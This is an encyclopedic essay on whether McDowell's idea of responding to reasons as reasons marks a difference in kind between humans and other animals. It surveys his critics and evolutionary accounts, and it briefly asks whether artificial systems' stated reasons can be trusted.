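# Responsiveness to Reasons: Whether It Separates Rational Agents from Other Animals, and What It Implies for Artificial Systems

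## Responding to a reason and recognising it as a reason

Responsiveness to reasons is the capacity to act or think in a certain way because something counts in favour of it. Philosophers since Aristotle have used some version of this capacity to distinguish humans, as "rational animals", from other animals. The philosopher John McDowell defends a modern form of this view. He holds that mature human beings respond to reasons as reasons, that other animals do not, and that this is a difference in kind. Some of his critics reply that other animals do the same thing to a lesser degree, and others that he draws the line in the wrong place. The dispute also bears on artificial systems, some of which now produce what look like reasons for their answers.

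### Two ways of fleeing a danger

A dog and its owner are crossing a field when a bull charges. Both run for the gate. The danger is a reason for both of them to run, and they run because of it.

Suppose a dog and a woman each run from a bull. Both respond to a reason, which means behaving in a way that something in the situation in fact favours. The woman can also ask whether the danger is reason enough to run. If the bull is chained to a post, she can stay where she is. If a small child is standing behind her, the danger is real but she ought to stay anyway. Responding to a reason as such means being moved by a consideration while able to ask whether it is a good enough reason. On McDowell's view, only the woman does that.

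In *Sellars and the Space of Reasons*, McDowell (2018) gives the example of an animal fleeing danger. He writes that the animal responds to something that is in fact a reason, but not to it "as the reason it is". To respond to it as a reason, the animal would have to step back from its inclination to run and ask whether it should have that inclination. He thinks language makes this stepping back possible.

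The woman does not have to stop and think. "It is enough that one could," McDowell writes in a passage quoted in *Agent and Person*, a thesis chapter on his work. If McDowell is right, the woman differs from the dog because she could have stopped to think, though she didn't. Both run for the same gate, so the difference may not show in their behaviour at all, which is one reason why evidence on the question is hard to get.

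McDowell grants that an animal avoiding danger is doing what makes sense in its predicament, and may do so inventively. He says it is in some sense justified in taking itself to be in danger, and he is even willing to call its awareness of a predator knowledge. He contrasts his view with that of Descartes, who took animals for automata. Experiments support McDowell's concession. Technology Networks' *Escape Behavior is not a Reflex* describes mice that explored a maze until a dark spot expanded overhead, like a swooping bird of prey. The mice ran straight to a shelter they knew, even when the spot appeared between them and the shelter. A reflex that only drove them away from the threat would have sent them in the opposite direction. A mouse can therefore aim at safety when it flees, though the experiment leaves open whether it can question its own urge to flee.

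Philosophers in this debate often separate sentience, the capacity to feel and be aware, from sapience, the capacity to think with concepts and give reasons. The frightened dog is sentient. McDowell claims that it lacks sapience, but a creature without sapience can still suffer.

### Reasons and mere causes

The question "What was the reason she ran?" is ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes normative reasons, the facts that favour an act, from motivating reasons, the considerations in light of which someone acts. It also recognises reasons that explain an act but neither favour it nor moved the agent.

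One consideration often plays more than one of these roles. A finance minister may tax sugary drinks because the tax will reduce child obesity, and that fact also favours the tax. A corrupt minister may introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The company's profits motivate her, but they do not favour her introducing the tax as minister. The roles can differ further when the agent is mistaken. Othello kills Desdemona for her supposed infidelity. She has been faithful, so there is no fact of infidelity to favour any action. The fact that he believes she was unfaithful explains the killing, but when he acts he is thinking about what he thinks she has done, not about his own beliefs.

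The same can happen to the woman in the field. Suppose the charging animal is a friendly calf, and in poor light she mistakes it for a dangerous animal. Nothing then favours running, but she still acts on the supposed danger, and her mistake explains why she runs.

A mere cause differs from all of these. If the bull catches the woman and throws her over the gate, the blow explains why she is on the other side, but she did not go there in light of any consideration.

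The dog heads for the way out, and would presumably head somewhere else if the gate were shut, so its flight is clearly different from being thrown over a gate. The danger is a normative reason to run, and the dog is sensitive to it. It is harder to settle whether the danger is also the dog's own reason, the consideration in the light of which it runs.

Many philosophers think that acting for a reason requires taking something to count in favour of what one does. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts from Warren Quinn, a man turns on a radio simply because he is disposed to, though he sees nothing that counts in favour of it. He does not seem to be acting for a reason. Opponents answer that animals and young children might act for reasons without having the concepts to represent their acts as good.

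Whether a dog can take danger as a reason to run depends on what "taking" means. Some say it means believing that the danger is a reason, which seems a lot to ask of a dog. Others say it is more like perceiving the danger as calling for running, which a dog could plausibly do. McDowell instead requires the ability to question the apparent reason. Danger can strike an animal as calling for running even if the animal can't ask whether it really does.

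McDowell is not entirely consistent about what the dog is left with. Macdonald's *The Two Natures*, a critical essay to which McDowell replied, gives a stark summary of his view, on which the pull of a reason becomes just the power of a cause without the capacity for critical reflection. That would put the dog's flight in the same category as the blow from the bull. McDowell's 2018 essay is more generous and says that a fleeing animal is not merely doing what comes naturally to it. But two pages later it says that when an agent can step back, her behaviour is "no longer the mere outcome of forces" in an animal's nature, which suggests that the dog's behaviour is just such an outcome. The more generous reading fits the mice better, and it is the one his critics need to answer.

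### The space of reasons and the realm of law

McDowell takes his central image from the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Sellars asks when a remark such as "This is green" expresses knowledge. Reliably producing those words in front of green things in good light does not seem to be enough, because a thermometer is reliable about temperature in the same way, and we do not normally credit it with knowing anything.

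Sellars accepted that the speaker must be reliable, but added that she must also recognise the authority of her own report. The report has authority because other people can infer from it that something green is there. She has to know that her saying "This is green" in standard conditions is a good sign of a green object. So nobody can know a single fact by observation without knowing many other things, including something about what counts as good light.

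Sellars wrote that to call a state knowledge is to place it in the logical space of reasons, the space "of justifying and being able to justify what one says", rather than to describe it empirically. So the original phrase is about knowledge, and about speakers who can answer when someone challenges them. Sellars linked knowledge to being a speaker by holding that all awareness of facts depends on having a language.

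McDowell points out that Sellars used the idea more widely than this one remark suggests, and he applies it to thought about the world in general and to intentional action. We understand the woman's running by seeing how it makes sense given what she believes and wants. We can then ask how those beliefs and wants make sense. In this wider use, the space of reasons is the domain in which we assess states and claims as justified or unjustified, rather than merely describing them as caused.

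In *Mind and World* (1994), McDowell contrasted this with what he called the realm of law, which is nature as the natural sciences explain it, by showing that events are instances of how things generally happen. The running of the woman in the field can be explained in both ways. A physiologist could trace the signals from her eyes to her legs and show that bodies like hers regularly behave this way. A friend could say that she saw the bull was loose and knew the gate was close. The friend's explanation shows that running was what she rationally ought to have done, or close to it, while the physiologist's explanation doesn't use that idea.

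McDowell has since corrected the contrast he drew in *Mind and World*, which gave the impression that every explanation must either fall in the space of reasons or appeal to natural law. Biological explanations are a counterexample. We explain a heart by what hearts are for, which appeals neither to a law of nature nor to the heart's reasons. McDowell now treats explanation by law as just one vivid example of explanation outside the space of reasons. The division he cares about is between explanations that appeal to responsiveness to reasons as such and all other explanations.

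A trained dog and a person who has learned to speak both have a second nature, meaning capacities and habits that they acquired through upbringing and that have become natural to them. In his reply to Macdonald, McDowell says that natural science can account for the dog's performances but not for human acts whose explanation depends on reasons as such. He insists that those acts are still natural, because a second nature is part of nature.

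Macdonald doubts McDowell's view that responsiveness to reasons lies beyond scientific explanation. Explaining something by its function already involves a standard of success and failure, since a heart can fail to do what it is for. And reinforcement, the process by which rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent, can produce functions during a single life, much as natural selection does over generations. McDowell replies that he need not prove his view, because only a prejudice in favour of science makes it the default assumption that science extends this far. This reply fairly defends his right to hold the view, but it does little to persuade someone who starts out expecting science to explain responsiveness to reasons.

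### Three things "discontinuity" can mean

People who say that human and animal minds are discontinuous may mean that humans and animals differ by a large, measurable amount in some ability. They may mean that the difference is one of kind, so that no amount of improvement would turn the animal's capacity into the human one. Or they may mean that what humans do needs a different sort of explanation. These claims need different support, and it is easy to confuse them.

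A large difference in ability is not necessarily a difference in kind. The dog can smell the bull long before the woman can, and can detect traces too faint for her to notice. Yet both use the same sort of organ, and a person whose sense of smell improved enough could do what the dog does. Reasoning might be similar, with people keeping track of many considerations and dogs of only a few. By contrast, giving a temperature reading differs in kind from explaining why anyone should trust it, because making a thermometer more accurate brings it no closer to giving that explanation.

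Psychologists do not always distinguish responding to a reason from recognising it as a reason. Charles Darwin called the difference between human and animal minds one of degree, not kind. In *Darwin's mistake*, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argued that he was wrong, and that biological continuity hides an equally deep mental discontinuity. But they located the discontinuity in the degree to which animals can approximate reasoning about relations between relations, such as seeing that two pairs of objects are alike because the members of each pair match. Experiments can support or undermine this claim. Even if it is correct, it does not show that animals cannot respond to reasons as reasons, because a creature might be poor at abstract comparison and still be able to question an urge to run.

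The sense that concerns explanation is the least familiar of the three, and it matters most for reading McDowell. Sachs (2011), in *The Shape of a Good Question*, interprets him as accepting continuity between humans and other animals when explaining scientifically how humans evolved, but insisting on discontinuity when describing what any creature must be like to experience a world at all. McDowell himself has said that stressing the discontinuity for one purpose does not conflict with stressing the continuity for another. Sellars had already suggested, similarly, that the step from animal behaviour to conceptual thought is an irreducible jump in the picture of ourselves that we live by, but is in some sense reducible in the scientific picture.

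Richard Rorty, a pragmatist who followed Darwin on this point, granted that we explain rational behaviour in a distinctive way but doubted that this mattered much. He asked whether the gap between elementary particles and rationality is any bigger than the gap between elementary particles and monogamy in birds. This is a good question, because many things resist explanation in terms of physics, and we do not conclude that each of them divides the animal kingdom in two. McDowell needs a further argument to show that creatures whose behaviour we explain in this distinctive way are themselves a distinctive kind of creature.

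### What the parties disagree about

Philosophers disagree mainly about what it takes to respond to a reason as a reason. McDowell requires the ability to step back, and Robert Brandom, another philosopher influenced by Sellars, requires taking part in the social practice of giving and asking for reasons. Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, requires less. She argues that animals can occupy "islands of practical rationality", where they have reasons for action that are their own but bound to a particular context. For example, an animal might act on a reason among its rivals but be unable to use the same reasoning anywhere else.

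Some of the disagreement is only about words. McDowell uses "conceptual capacities" to mean the capacities exercised in judgement by a thinker who can examine the reasons for it, and he admits that this is a choice of terminology. Someone who says that a fleeing dog has the concept of danger may therefore agree with him about the facts. But the difference between creatures that can step back and examine their reasons and creatures that cannot is more than a matter of words, and McDowell thinks a follower of Sellars cannot give it up.

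Being human is not enough to meet the requirement, since McDowell regards human infants as mere animals, distinctive only in their potential. Chimpanzees and artificial systems are obvious test cases. Artificial systems can produce the words of someone weighing a reason, but it is not obvious that they are weighing anything.

McDowell connects stepping back with freedom, because once the woman can ask whether to run, it is up to her whether she does. If she runs and leaves the child behind, we may blame her, but few people would blame the dog in the same way. Anyone who wants to trust an artificial system's stated reasons, or hold the system responsible for what it does, has to decide whether it is enough like the woman for that to make sense.

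## McDowell's case for a difference in kind

*Mind and World* is mainly about human belief. McDowell wanted to explain how our thinking can be about the world at all, and his explanation had consequences for animals that he then had to defend. The explanation starts from a puzzle about perception. When a woman looks across a field and comes to believe that a bull is loose, she does so because light from the bull has reached her eyes. Yet she is responsible for the belief, since she can have good or bad reasons for it and can give it up. It is hard to see how something that merely happens to her could give her a reason.

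McDowell's argument has roughly these steps:

1. A belief about the world must answer to experience. Otherwise nothing would make it a belief about the world.
2. It answers to experience only if experience can justify it, and not merely cause it.
3. A bare sensory impact can cause a belief but cannot justify one.
4. Other beliefs can justify a belief, but if nothing else can, our thinking loses its hold on the world.
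5. So experience must justify beliefs, and to do that it must already involve conceptual capacities.
6. Conceptual capacities belong to a thinker who can examine the reasons for what she thinks.
7. So only a thinker who can examine her reasons has experience of this kind.

### From sensory impact to conceptual experience

McDowell restated the argument in a 1999 lecture, which Willaschek (2000) published in *Reason and Nature*. He says that before we take up the sceptic's question, whether our beliefs amount to knowledge, we have to understand how a belief can have any content, so that the world could make it right or wrong. He calls this worry transcendental because it concerns how thought about an objective world is possible at all.

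Pietroski (1996) gives an example in a review of the book. Sherlock Holmes and Dr Watson look at the same body, and only Holmes judges that a snake killed the victim. His reason is that there are certain marks on the skin and that snake bites leave such marks. If Watson asks why Holmes believes the marks are there, Holmes will soon run out of beliefs to cite and say that he can see the marks. McDowell wants to know what the seeing contributes.

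One answer is that Holmes receives a raw sensory impact and then applies concepts to it. Sellars called this idea the Myth of the Given, the mistake of thinking that something without conceptual content can support a belief. McDowell compares the raw impact to a dent in a wax tablet. The fact that the dent has a certain shape might be evidence of what made it, but the dent itself does not represent anything as being so, and so it cannot favour one conclusion over another. If such an impact simply made Holmes believe in the marks, it would excuse his belief without giving him a reason for it.

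The American philosopher Donald Davidson held that "nothing can count as a reason for holding a belief except another belief". On his view, experience causes beliefs, but we justify them by how well they fit with our other beliefs. McDowell objects that a set of beliefs could then fit together perfectly without the world having any rational bearing on them. Davidson argued that most of anyone's beliefs must be true. Even a brain in a vat would have mostly true beliefs, he thought, because they would be about its electronic surroundings. McDowell replies that this does not answer his objection, because it takes for granted that the brain's states are about something.

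Pietroski objects that truth is already a relation between a belief and the world, so someone who accepts Davidson's argument has little reason to fear that thought has lost contact with reality. McDowell assumes that causes alone cannot settle what a belief is about, and Wright makes the related objection, in *Human Nature?* (1996), that this dismisses the philosophers who have tried to explain content in natural terms. This is a gap in McDowell's argument, because the theories of biological function that Macdonald defends against him attempt such an explanation.

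McDowell proposes that experience has conceptual content from the start. Holmes sees *that there are marks on the skin*, and he judges the same thing if he trusts his eyes. Seeing this draws on his conceptual capacities, although he does not choose to use them. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal even to someone who has measured them. She cannot change how they look, but she can refuse to believe that they are unequal.

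Even so, McDowell thinks we have some responsibility for what we passively experience. He imagines a man who lived through the Salem witch trials and later reproaches himself for having seen certain women as witches. The man could not help seeing them that way at the time, but he can blame himself for having had such a concept ready for use.

Wright points out that giving experience conceptual content is not enough to connect thought to the world. If experience were linked to the world only causally, McDowell would just have added experiences to Davidson's system of beliefs. So McDowell also holds that facts are things we can think. When perception goes well, Holmes takes in the fact that there are marks on the skin, without inferring it from a mental picture.

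### An environment and a world

McDowell borrows a contrast from the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer. Other animals live in an environment and are sensitive to the features that matter to them, such as food, rivals and escape routes. Rational animals have a world in view, meaning that they take in how things are, including things that make no difference to what they are doing, and can think about them.

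The dog in the field is sensitive to the gate as a way out, while the woman can see that the gate is rusty, believe that it was there last year and later find out that she was wrong. Having a world in view means having experiences that present things as being so, and McDowell has argued that such experiences require the conceptual capacities of a reflective thinker. It follows that the dog has no view of a world at all, and sharper eyesight would not give it one. The argument about human belief therefore implies that the dog and the woman differ in kind, not just in how much they know about the world.

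In 1994 McDowell described the animal's side of the contrast rather bleakly. On his account, an animal's immediate biological needs determine its problems and opportunities, and its life consists of dealing with these as they come.

Wright thinks the contrast fails for pain. McDowell cannot say that an animal has our experience with the concepts taken away, because what remained would be the Given again. By the same reasoning, a dog without the concept of pain cannot be in a state that is otherwise just like ours. Wright says this does "great violence" to how we ordinarily think, since nobody supposes a creature needs the concept of pain to hurt.

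McDowell accepts that animals feel pain but denies that their sentience amounts to experience in his demanding sense, in which experience presents an objective world to a thinker. These claims are consistent, but they make a dog's pain hard to describe, because McDowell can say neither that it is the same as ours nor part of ours.

### Second nature and upbringing

McDowell also has to explain how members of an animal species come to have these capacities. He wants to avoid two accounts. One, which he calls bald naturalism, holds that natural science can capture in its own terms everything we say about reasons. Wright, who is otherwise critical of McDowell, agrees that this looks hopeless. A scientist might identify an experience and a belief with two brain states and find that one causes the other, but this description would not show that the experience *supports* the belief.

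The other account is rampant platonism, on which reasons form a realm of their own that has nothing to do with human life. The philosopher Tumulty explains that this makes reason something like a supernatural force. It becomes a mystery how humans can be rational, or why we should be responsible when we fail to be. McDowell instead wants our rational freedom to be "our own special way of living an animal life".

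McDowell takes Aristotle's account of ethical upbringing as his model. A well brought-up child comes to see that a friend's distress is a reason to help. That reason would have been there even if nobody had taught the child to notice it. With upbringing, seeing such reasons becomes a habit of thought, a second nature. McDowell thinks we learn to recognise reasons of every sort in this way, and he calls this upbringing *Bildung*, a German word meaning roughly "formation".

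In *Mind and World*, McDowell claims that human beings "are born mere animals" and become thinkers and agents chiefly by being brought into language. Bakhurst (2015) quotes this claim in *Training, Transformation and Education* and observes that views like it usually picture the infant as conforming to correct usage before it has any reason to, and only gradually coming to understand what it is doing. On this view, every child passes from one kind to the other while growing up. The change can be gradual even if the difference is one of kind, much as someone can slowly lose a language and end up not speaking it at all. But during part of childhood, McDowell's question will have no clear answer.

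Wright doubts that any of this separates McDowell from the rampant platonist. Someone who believes in a special non-natural faculty for detecting reasons can agree that an ordinary upbringing activates it. Wright also asks how Aristotle's model could extend to logic. Ethics may depend in part on what human life happens to be like, but it is hard to believe that the laws of logic do.

In his replies in Willaschek's volume, McDowell says that he needs very little from the idea of second nature. He argues that learning to respond to reasons is a normal part of human maturation, no more mysterious than puberty. He even regrets remarking in *Mind and World* that human biology gives reason a "foothold" in the realm of law, because this implied more continuity with the rest of nature than he needs.

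The comparison with puberty helps make reason look less magical, but it does not explain why a child's training ends in responsiveness to reasons as such while a dog's ends in rolling over on command. McDowell can say that human beings are born with a potential that dogs lack, which is surely true but mostly restates what we wanted to understand.

### How McDowell revised the view

*Mind and World* left animals outside the space of reasons, but McDowell's later work counts the fleeing dog as responding to a reason. In the replies of 2000 he describes the distinctively human capacity as responsiveness to reasons *as such*, and in "Conceptual Capacities in Perception" (2006) he uses the phrase to define rationality. *Agent and Person* quotes his remark that this wording leaves room for responsiveness to reasons in animals that are not rational.

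As McDowell defines "conceptual", having a concept takes more than the ability to tell things apart, so a dog that recognises its owner's car among others does not thereby have the concept of a car. This stipulation makes the link between concepts and reflection (step 6) true by definition, so there is no point in disputing it. One can still dispute whether experience must involve concepts in this demanding sense to justify a belief.

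McDowell also became more willing to credit animals with awareness of things. In a passage from 2002 that Macdonald quotes, he says that a cat really is aware of its prey. "What Myth?" (2007), a reply to the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, goes a little further. A cat and a person can both respond to a gap big enough to go through. McDowell accepts that one description may fit both responses, but says that the person's can still be an exercise of her rationality.

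This account is less stark than the older one, on which animals are driven by immediate biological needs, because it gives the cat a skilled way of dealing with its surroundings that people have too. But McDowell keeps Gadamer's contrast, since he holds that only the person's awareness of the gap belongs to a view of the world. Some readers have taken the essay to reaffirm the older account, and on the central point they are right. McDowell has given up only the suggestion that we could always see the difference in what the two creatures do.

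In his last revision, "Avoiding the Myth of the Given" (2008, reprinted 2009), McDowell withdrew the claim that experience has propositional content, the kind of content that a whole sentence expresses. In *Mind and World*, someone looking at a red cube sees that there is a red cube in front of her. On the later view, her experience presents the cube with its colour and shape, which she may or may not then put into words. McDowell calls such content intuitional, after Kant's term for what the senses present. If a birdwatcher sees a cardinal and knows at once what it is, a companion who has never heard of cardinals may still see the bird just as she does.

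This brings other animals closer to rational agents than McDowell intends. If the companion can see the bird without having the concept of a cardinal, it is unclear why a cat could not see it with no concepts at all. McDowell answers that the companion's experience still has the kind of unity that a judgement has. She could pick out any aspect of it and make a judgement about it, even if she had to learn a new word first. McDowell therefore keeps the distinction between rational agents and other animals, but it now depends on a form that experience is supposed to have before anyone judges anything.

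*Intuitional Content or Avoiding the Myth of the Given* argues that that form commits McDowell to a basic layer of empirical concepts that no experience could lead us to revise, and that this is incoherent. Such a layer would certainly be awkward for him, because he has always insisted that a rational thinker must be ready to revise any of her ways of thinking.

### From justification to reflection

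McDowell's argument is weakest in its claim that only a creature able to examine its reasons can have experience that justifies beliefs. Even if experience does justify our beliefs, that claim does not obviously follow.

Wright suggests that McDowell has been misled by an analogy with inference. When Holmes infers that a snake killed the victim, his reason has to be something with content, namely his belief about the marks. McDowell assumes that perception works the same way, with an experience in place of the belief. But perhaps nothing has to play that role, and Holmes's belief about the marks is justified because he formed it by sight and justifiably takes his sight to be working well.

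If Wright is right, perceptual beliefs can be justified even if experience has no conceptual content. But his suggestion, as it stands, does little to show that animals' beliefs are justified. A creature that justifiably takes its sight to be working well has views about the sources of its beliefs, and this sounds very like McDowell's reflective thinker. To include the dog, we would have to say that good eyesight is enough, even if the dog has no view about its eyesight. Sellars's comparison with the thermometer was meant to rule that out.

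Wright makes another, more damaging suggestion. Even if an experience can justify a belief only when the thinker brings concepts to it, a creature without those concepts might still have the experience. The experience need only be one that a thinker with the right concepts would have to conceptualise in a certain way. McDowell already says something similar about facts. It can be a fact that there are marks on the skin even if nobody ever thinks so, provided that somebody could. Wright sees no reason why experiences should be different. On this view, the woman and the dog could have the same experience of the bull, but only the woman could use it as a reason.

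McDowell can reply that Wright has brought back the Given. If a raw experience makes it right to think "that is a bull" and wrong to think "that is a cow", then it stands in a rational relation to those thoughts, which McDowell argued nothing without conceptual content can do. This is a fair reply, but it depends entirely on the premise that only conceptual content can stand in rational relations. Anyone who thinks, as McDowell himself came to think, that a dog's perception of a bull gives it a reason to run has some cause to doubt that premise.

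McDowell's later view of experience is also closer to Wright's than it first appears. Both now hold that experience provides something that is fit for judgement but does not yet have the form of a judgement. They still disagree about whether a creature that cannot judge could have this kind of experience.

Alan Thomas, a philosopher who approaches the book through Kant, thinks the exclusion of animals rests on a mistake. Kant used the word "synthesis" for the mind's combining of what the senses deliver. Some of this combining happens below the level of concepts. A dog facing a bull presumably combines a dark shape, a bellow and a smell into one approaching thing. Judging that the bull is loose is a further achievement, and it makes sense to talk of responsibility and criticism only at that level. Thomas argues that McDowell conflates the basic combining with judgment because he identifies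 the space of reasons with the space of responsible, critical freedom. McDowell therefore wrongly excludes animals, whose minds do the basic combining.

The best reply to the charge that McDowell confuses perceptual unity with judgement starts from a claim of Kant's on which McDowell relies heavily. Kant wrote that the same function gives unity to a judgement and to what we perceive. McDowell deliberately follows him in claiming that one set of capacities is responsible for both in a rational creature, but since 2008 he has said explicitly that perceiving is not yet judging. He can also accept that much processing occurs below the level of concepts. Pietroski notes that McDowell allows psychologists to find non-conceptual content in the causes of an experience, so long as they do not treat those causes as the thinker's reasons.

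This answers the charge of confusion, but it does not show that animals lack reasons. Even if the capacity to judge is what unifies human perception, the dog also perceives one bull rather than a scatter of sights and smells, so something else must unify its perception. McDowell has no argument that perception unified in another way could not present the dog with a danger, and so with a reason to run. Thomas's objection to McDowell's 1994 view therefore looks correct.

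This objection has much less force against McDowell's later view, on which the dog responds to reasons but cannot question them. But once he allows that an animal can know things and respond to reasons without conceptual capacities, his argument about perception cannot establish a difference in kind by itself. He has to show that the ability to step back from a reason and question it makes that difference.

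## Whether the claim is about evidence or about what thought requires

McDowell's case now rests on the ability to step back from a reason and question it. Suppose a primatologist reported that a chimpanzee had done this. If McDowell is claiming that humans have an ability that other animals lack, the report would count against his claim. But if he is explaining what it is to have a world in view, he could accept that the chimpanzee has a world in view too, without changing his explanation.

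On the empirical reading, McDowell's claim about animals resembles "only humans cook their food", which research could confirm or refute. On the transcendental reading, it concerns what must be so for anyone to have thoughts or experiences of an objective world. He would then have to support it by argument, as he tried to do in *Mind and World*, and observations of animals would be irrelevant.

### A claim about what experience is

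Sachs argues for the transcendental reading. He traces McDowell's approach to the British philosopher P. F. Strawson, whose book on Kant strongly influenced *Mind and World*. Strawson thought there are limits to what we can conceive of as a possible structure of experience, and he took Kant to have investigated those limits. Kant asked, for example, how we can experience unified objects in space and time. We have to answer this by working out what an experience of objects would need to be like, not by testing people's eyesight.

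Sachs calls McDowell's version of this project "transcendental description". It neither tries to revise our concepts of experience and the world nor produces testable theories. Sachs thinks that calling humans rational animals, in McDowell's sense, is part of an account of how perception can have any bearing on what we think, rather than a report of an empirical fact, such as that they walk on two legs and have no feathers. The woman in the field can see that a bull is loose only because she already has some view of a world with bulls and gates in it, and she has that view only because of what she and others have perceived. McDowell holds that neither the perception nor the view would be possible without the other.

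Sachs's main evidence is a passage near the end of *Mind and World*, where McDowell says that how there came to be animals capable of free, reflective thought is a perfectly good question. But he distinguishes two questions: how evolution produced a species whose members normally grow up to respond to meaning, and what responding to meaning *is*. Similarly, a historian could explain how people came to use shells and coins as money without explaining what makes something money. In fact, the historian needs some idea of what money is to know which shells to write about.

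Sachs therefore sums up McDowell's position as "scientifically (empirically), continuity; philosophically (transcendentally), discontinuity". McDowell accepts that biologists may look for as many intermediate steps between apes and humans as they like. He objects only if someone offers the resulting story as an account of what thinking is.

The formula also helps explain an odd footnote in which McDowell says that evolutionary questions come as close as good questions can to the philosophical questions he wants to get rid of. Those philosophical questions are about how anything could join reason and animal nature, on the assumption that the two are separate components. Asking how rational animals evolved is also asking how reason and animal life came together, but it doesn't require assuming that they were ever separate components.

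Sachs finds further support in McDowell's remark that continuity and discontinuity can serve different purposes. McDowell made it in reply to the philosopher Sabina Lovibond's essay *Practical reason and its animal precursors* (2006). McDowell doesn't specify the purposes in the remark, so identifying them with philosophical description and scientific explanation is Sachs's interpretation. On its own, the remark would fit the empirical reading just as well. A zoologist can group bats with birds when studying flight and with mice when studying ancestry, and both groupings are empirical.

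Sachs is probably right about McDowell's view of thought, but the transcendental reading fits less well with what McDowell says about animals. In his reply to Macdonald, McDowell defends a "venerable" tradition on which human beings are unique among living things because they are free. He calls the uniqueness of rational animals a metaphysical thought, so he clearly doesn't regard it as a laboratory hypothesis. But it is still a thought about living things, and it seems possible that some other living thing will turn out to be free too.

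McDowell sometimes describes his remarks about rational animals more modestly. Replying to a critic, McDowell (2011) says they are statements of what everyone knows and some people forget, not disputable doctrines. In a passage that Bakhurst quotes, McDowell says he would be happy for readers to respond "Of course!" to the point that conceptual capacities belong to the acquired nature of a mature human being. Perhaps everyone does know this about human beings, but the claim that no other animal has such capacities is not common knowledge, and many dog owners would deny it.

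### The naturalist challenge

Rorty and the philosopher Jennifer Welchman criticise McDowell from the standpoint of John Dewey, the American pragmatist who was among the first philosophers to take Darwin seriously. Rorty saw no breaks in the hierarchy of increasingly complex adjustments to new stimulation. It runs from amoebae adjusting to a change in water temperature, through bees dancing and chess players checkmating each other, to people starting scientific, artistic and political revolutions. He thought good Darwinians should want as few discontinuities as possible in the story of how we got from the apes to the Enlightenment.

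Rorty accepted that people differ from dogs but denied that this difference matters more, metaphysically, than the difference between dogs and crabs. A ranking by complexity cannot settle whether he was right. It puts the bee near the chess player, although only the chess player can explain why her move wins. Rorty could call that explanation another complex adjustment, and in a sense it is. McDowell would answer that she can also defend or retract it, and we cannot tell from the ranking how much weight to give that ability.

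Rorty had not always disliked sharp breaks. Crary (2012) points out in *Dogs and Concepts* that Rorty wrote in *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* (1979) that knowledge, concepts and the space of reasons all descend on a bright child at about the age of four, and that before then they did not exist in even the most primitive form. This transition is more abrupt than any McDowell needs, and Rorty accepted it while rejecting the supernatural.

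Welchman agrees with much of McDowell's project, which, like Dewey's, aims to show that values and meanings are part of nature. But she objects that, in McDowell's account, they appear only with reason, so nothing in the lives of other animals even anticipates ethical deliberation. She recommends a piecemeal approach, in which individuals without language might be initiated into some of a group's practices by non-linguistic means, which might awaken them to certain kinds of reasons. They would then inhabit a space of reasons, though a narrower one than that of members who speak. Her model is the attempt to teach language to chimpanzees. She adds that humans may not be the only animals whose nature it is to acquire a second nature, since great apes and perhaps some whales and dolphins also need to learn a way of life from others.

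Welchman proposes that some creatures without language could be in the space of reasons. McDowell denies this, so it would not be enough for him to reply that he accepts continuity in science. Whether she has found a counterexample depends on why these creatures' space of reasons is narrower than ours. An ape might learn to share food as its group does without being able to ask whether it should. It would then respond to a reason but not to a reason as such, which McDowell's later view already allows. Or the ape might be able to question reasons, but only about a few matters such as food and rank. It would then meet McDowell's condition, and he would have to move the boundary to include some creatures without language.

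More recent critics complain that McDowell's vocabulary makes it hard even to ask about such cases. Van Mazijk (2024), in *What naturalism?*, argues that talk of "second nature" and *Bildung* remains too detached from the sciences of mind and life. He would rather study how reason-giving evolved, using research on how primates follow each other's gaze and make gestures that come close to referring to things. McDowell can fairly reply that researchers must know what reason-giving is to explain its origin, but their work can still be relevant to which animals do it.

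### Small steps to a difference in kind

In *Philosophy and the Scientific Image of Man*, Sellars argued that conceptual thought could not have arrived bit by bit. This challenges the idea that there can be no difference in kind because evolution and upbringing are gradual, which can seem to follow. To think, he held, is to be able to measure one's thoughts by standards of correctness, relevance and evidence. A thought can be supported or refuted only within a framework of other thoughts, so the framework comes before its parts and nobody could have assembled it one concept at a time. Sellars found it hard to avoid concluding that conceptual thinking began with a jump, and that human beings came into existence with it. He saw that this reasoning is the last defence of special creation.

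Sellars thought that we have two pictures of ourselves, and that the jump is irreducible only in one of them, the *manifest image*. This is the framework in which human beings first became aware of themselves, as later generations have refined it. It contains persons who act for reasons, and it can include careful observations, such as that litmus paper turns red in acid. The other picture, the *scientific image*, explains what we observe by postulating things we cannot perceive, such as particles and fields. Each is presented as complete, and Sellars wanted philosophers to fuse them, as we fuse the views from two eyes into a single view with depth.

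Sellars's example of how science might reduce it is the dance of the worker bee, which corresponds to the direction of a flower relative to the sun. This correspondence exists because of how bees evolved as a group, not because the flower trained the individual bee to dance this way. Sellars thought human concepts also came to fit the world through a group, since the environment teaches concepts to individuals only through family and community.

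The argument for a jump does not rule out a gradual change. Nobody could have been the only person ever to use money, because a shell is money only if other people will accept it. But the habit of accepting shells can spread slowly, from a few neighbours who sometimes trade in them to a region where everything has a price in shells, so money need not have begun on any particular day. Similarly, even if nobody could have just one concept, the members of a group could gradually have come to correct each other's calls, then to expect correction, and eventually to dispute it. No single generation need have made the jump, even though disputing a correction differs in kind from making a call more accurately.

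Several recent accounts of human evolution take this form. Rouse, in *The Evolution of Articulated Reasons*, describes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account, in which natural selection gave organisms reasons for what they do long before any of them could represent those reasons or give them to others. *Great ape interaction* (2023) traces the origins of linguistic meaning to gradual changes in social cognition, particularly in how a species can manipulate attention, and concludes that the last of these changes made humans, and only humans, "language ready". Van Mazijk (2024), in *Intentionality, pointing, and early symbolic cognition*, distinguishes pointing from the simpler social acts of living apes, such as following another's gaze or getting its attention, and discusses whether our ancestors were already pointing around the time of the earliest known stone tools.

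If any such account is right, the gradualness of evolution is no evidence against a difference in kind. But it does suggest that there were once creatures that only partly met McDowell's condition. Sachs lists the australopithecines and early species of *Homo* among our ancestors and relatives, and says that the process appears to have passed through "proto-rational animals". If some of them had survived, the boundary between rational animals and the rest would look much less tidy, so part of the gap we now see may be due to extinction.

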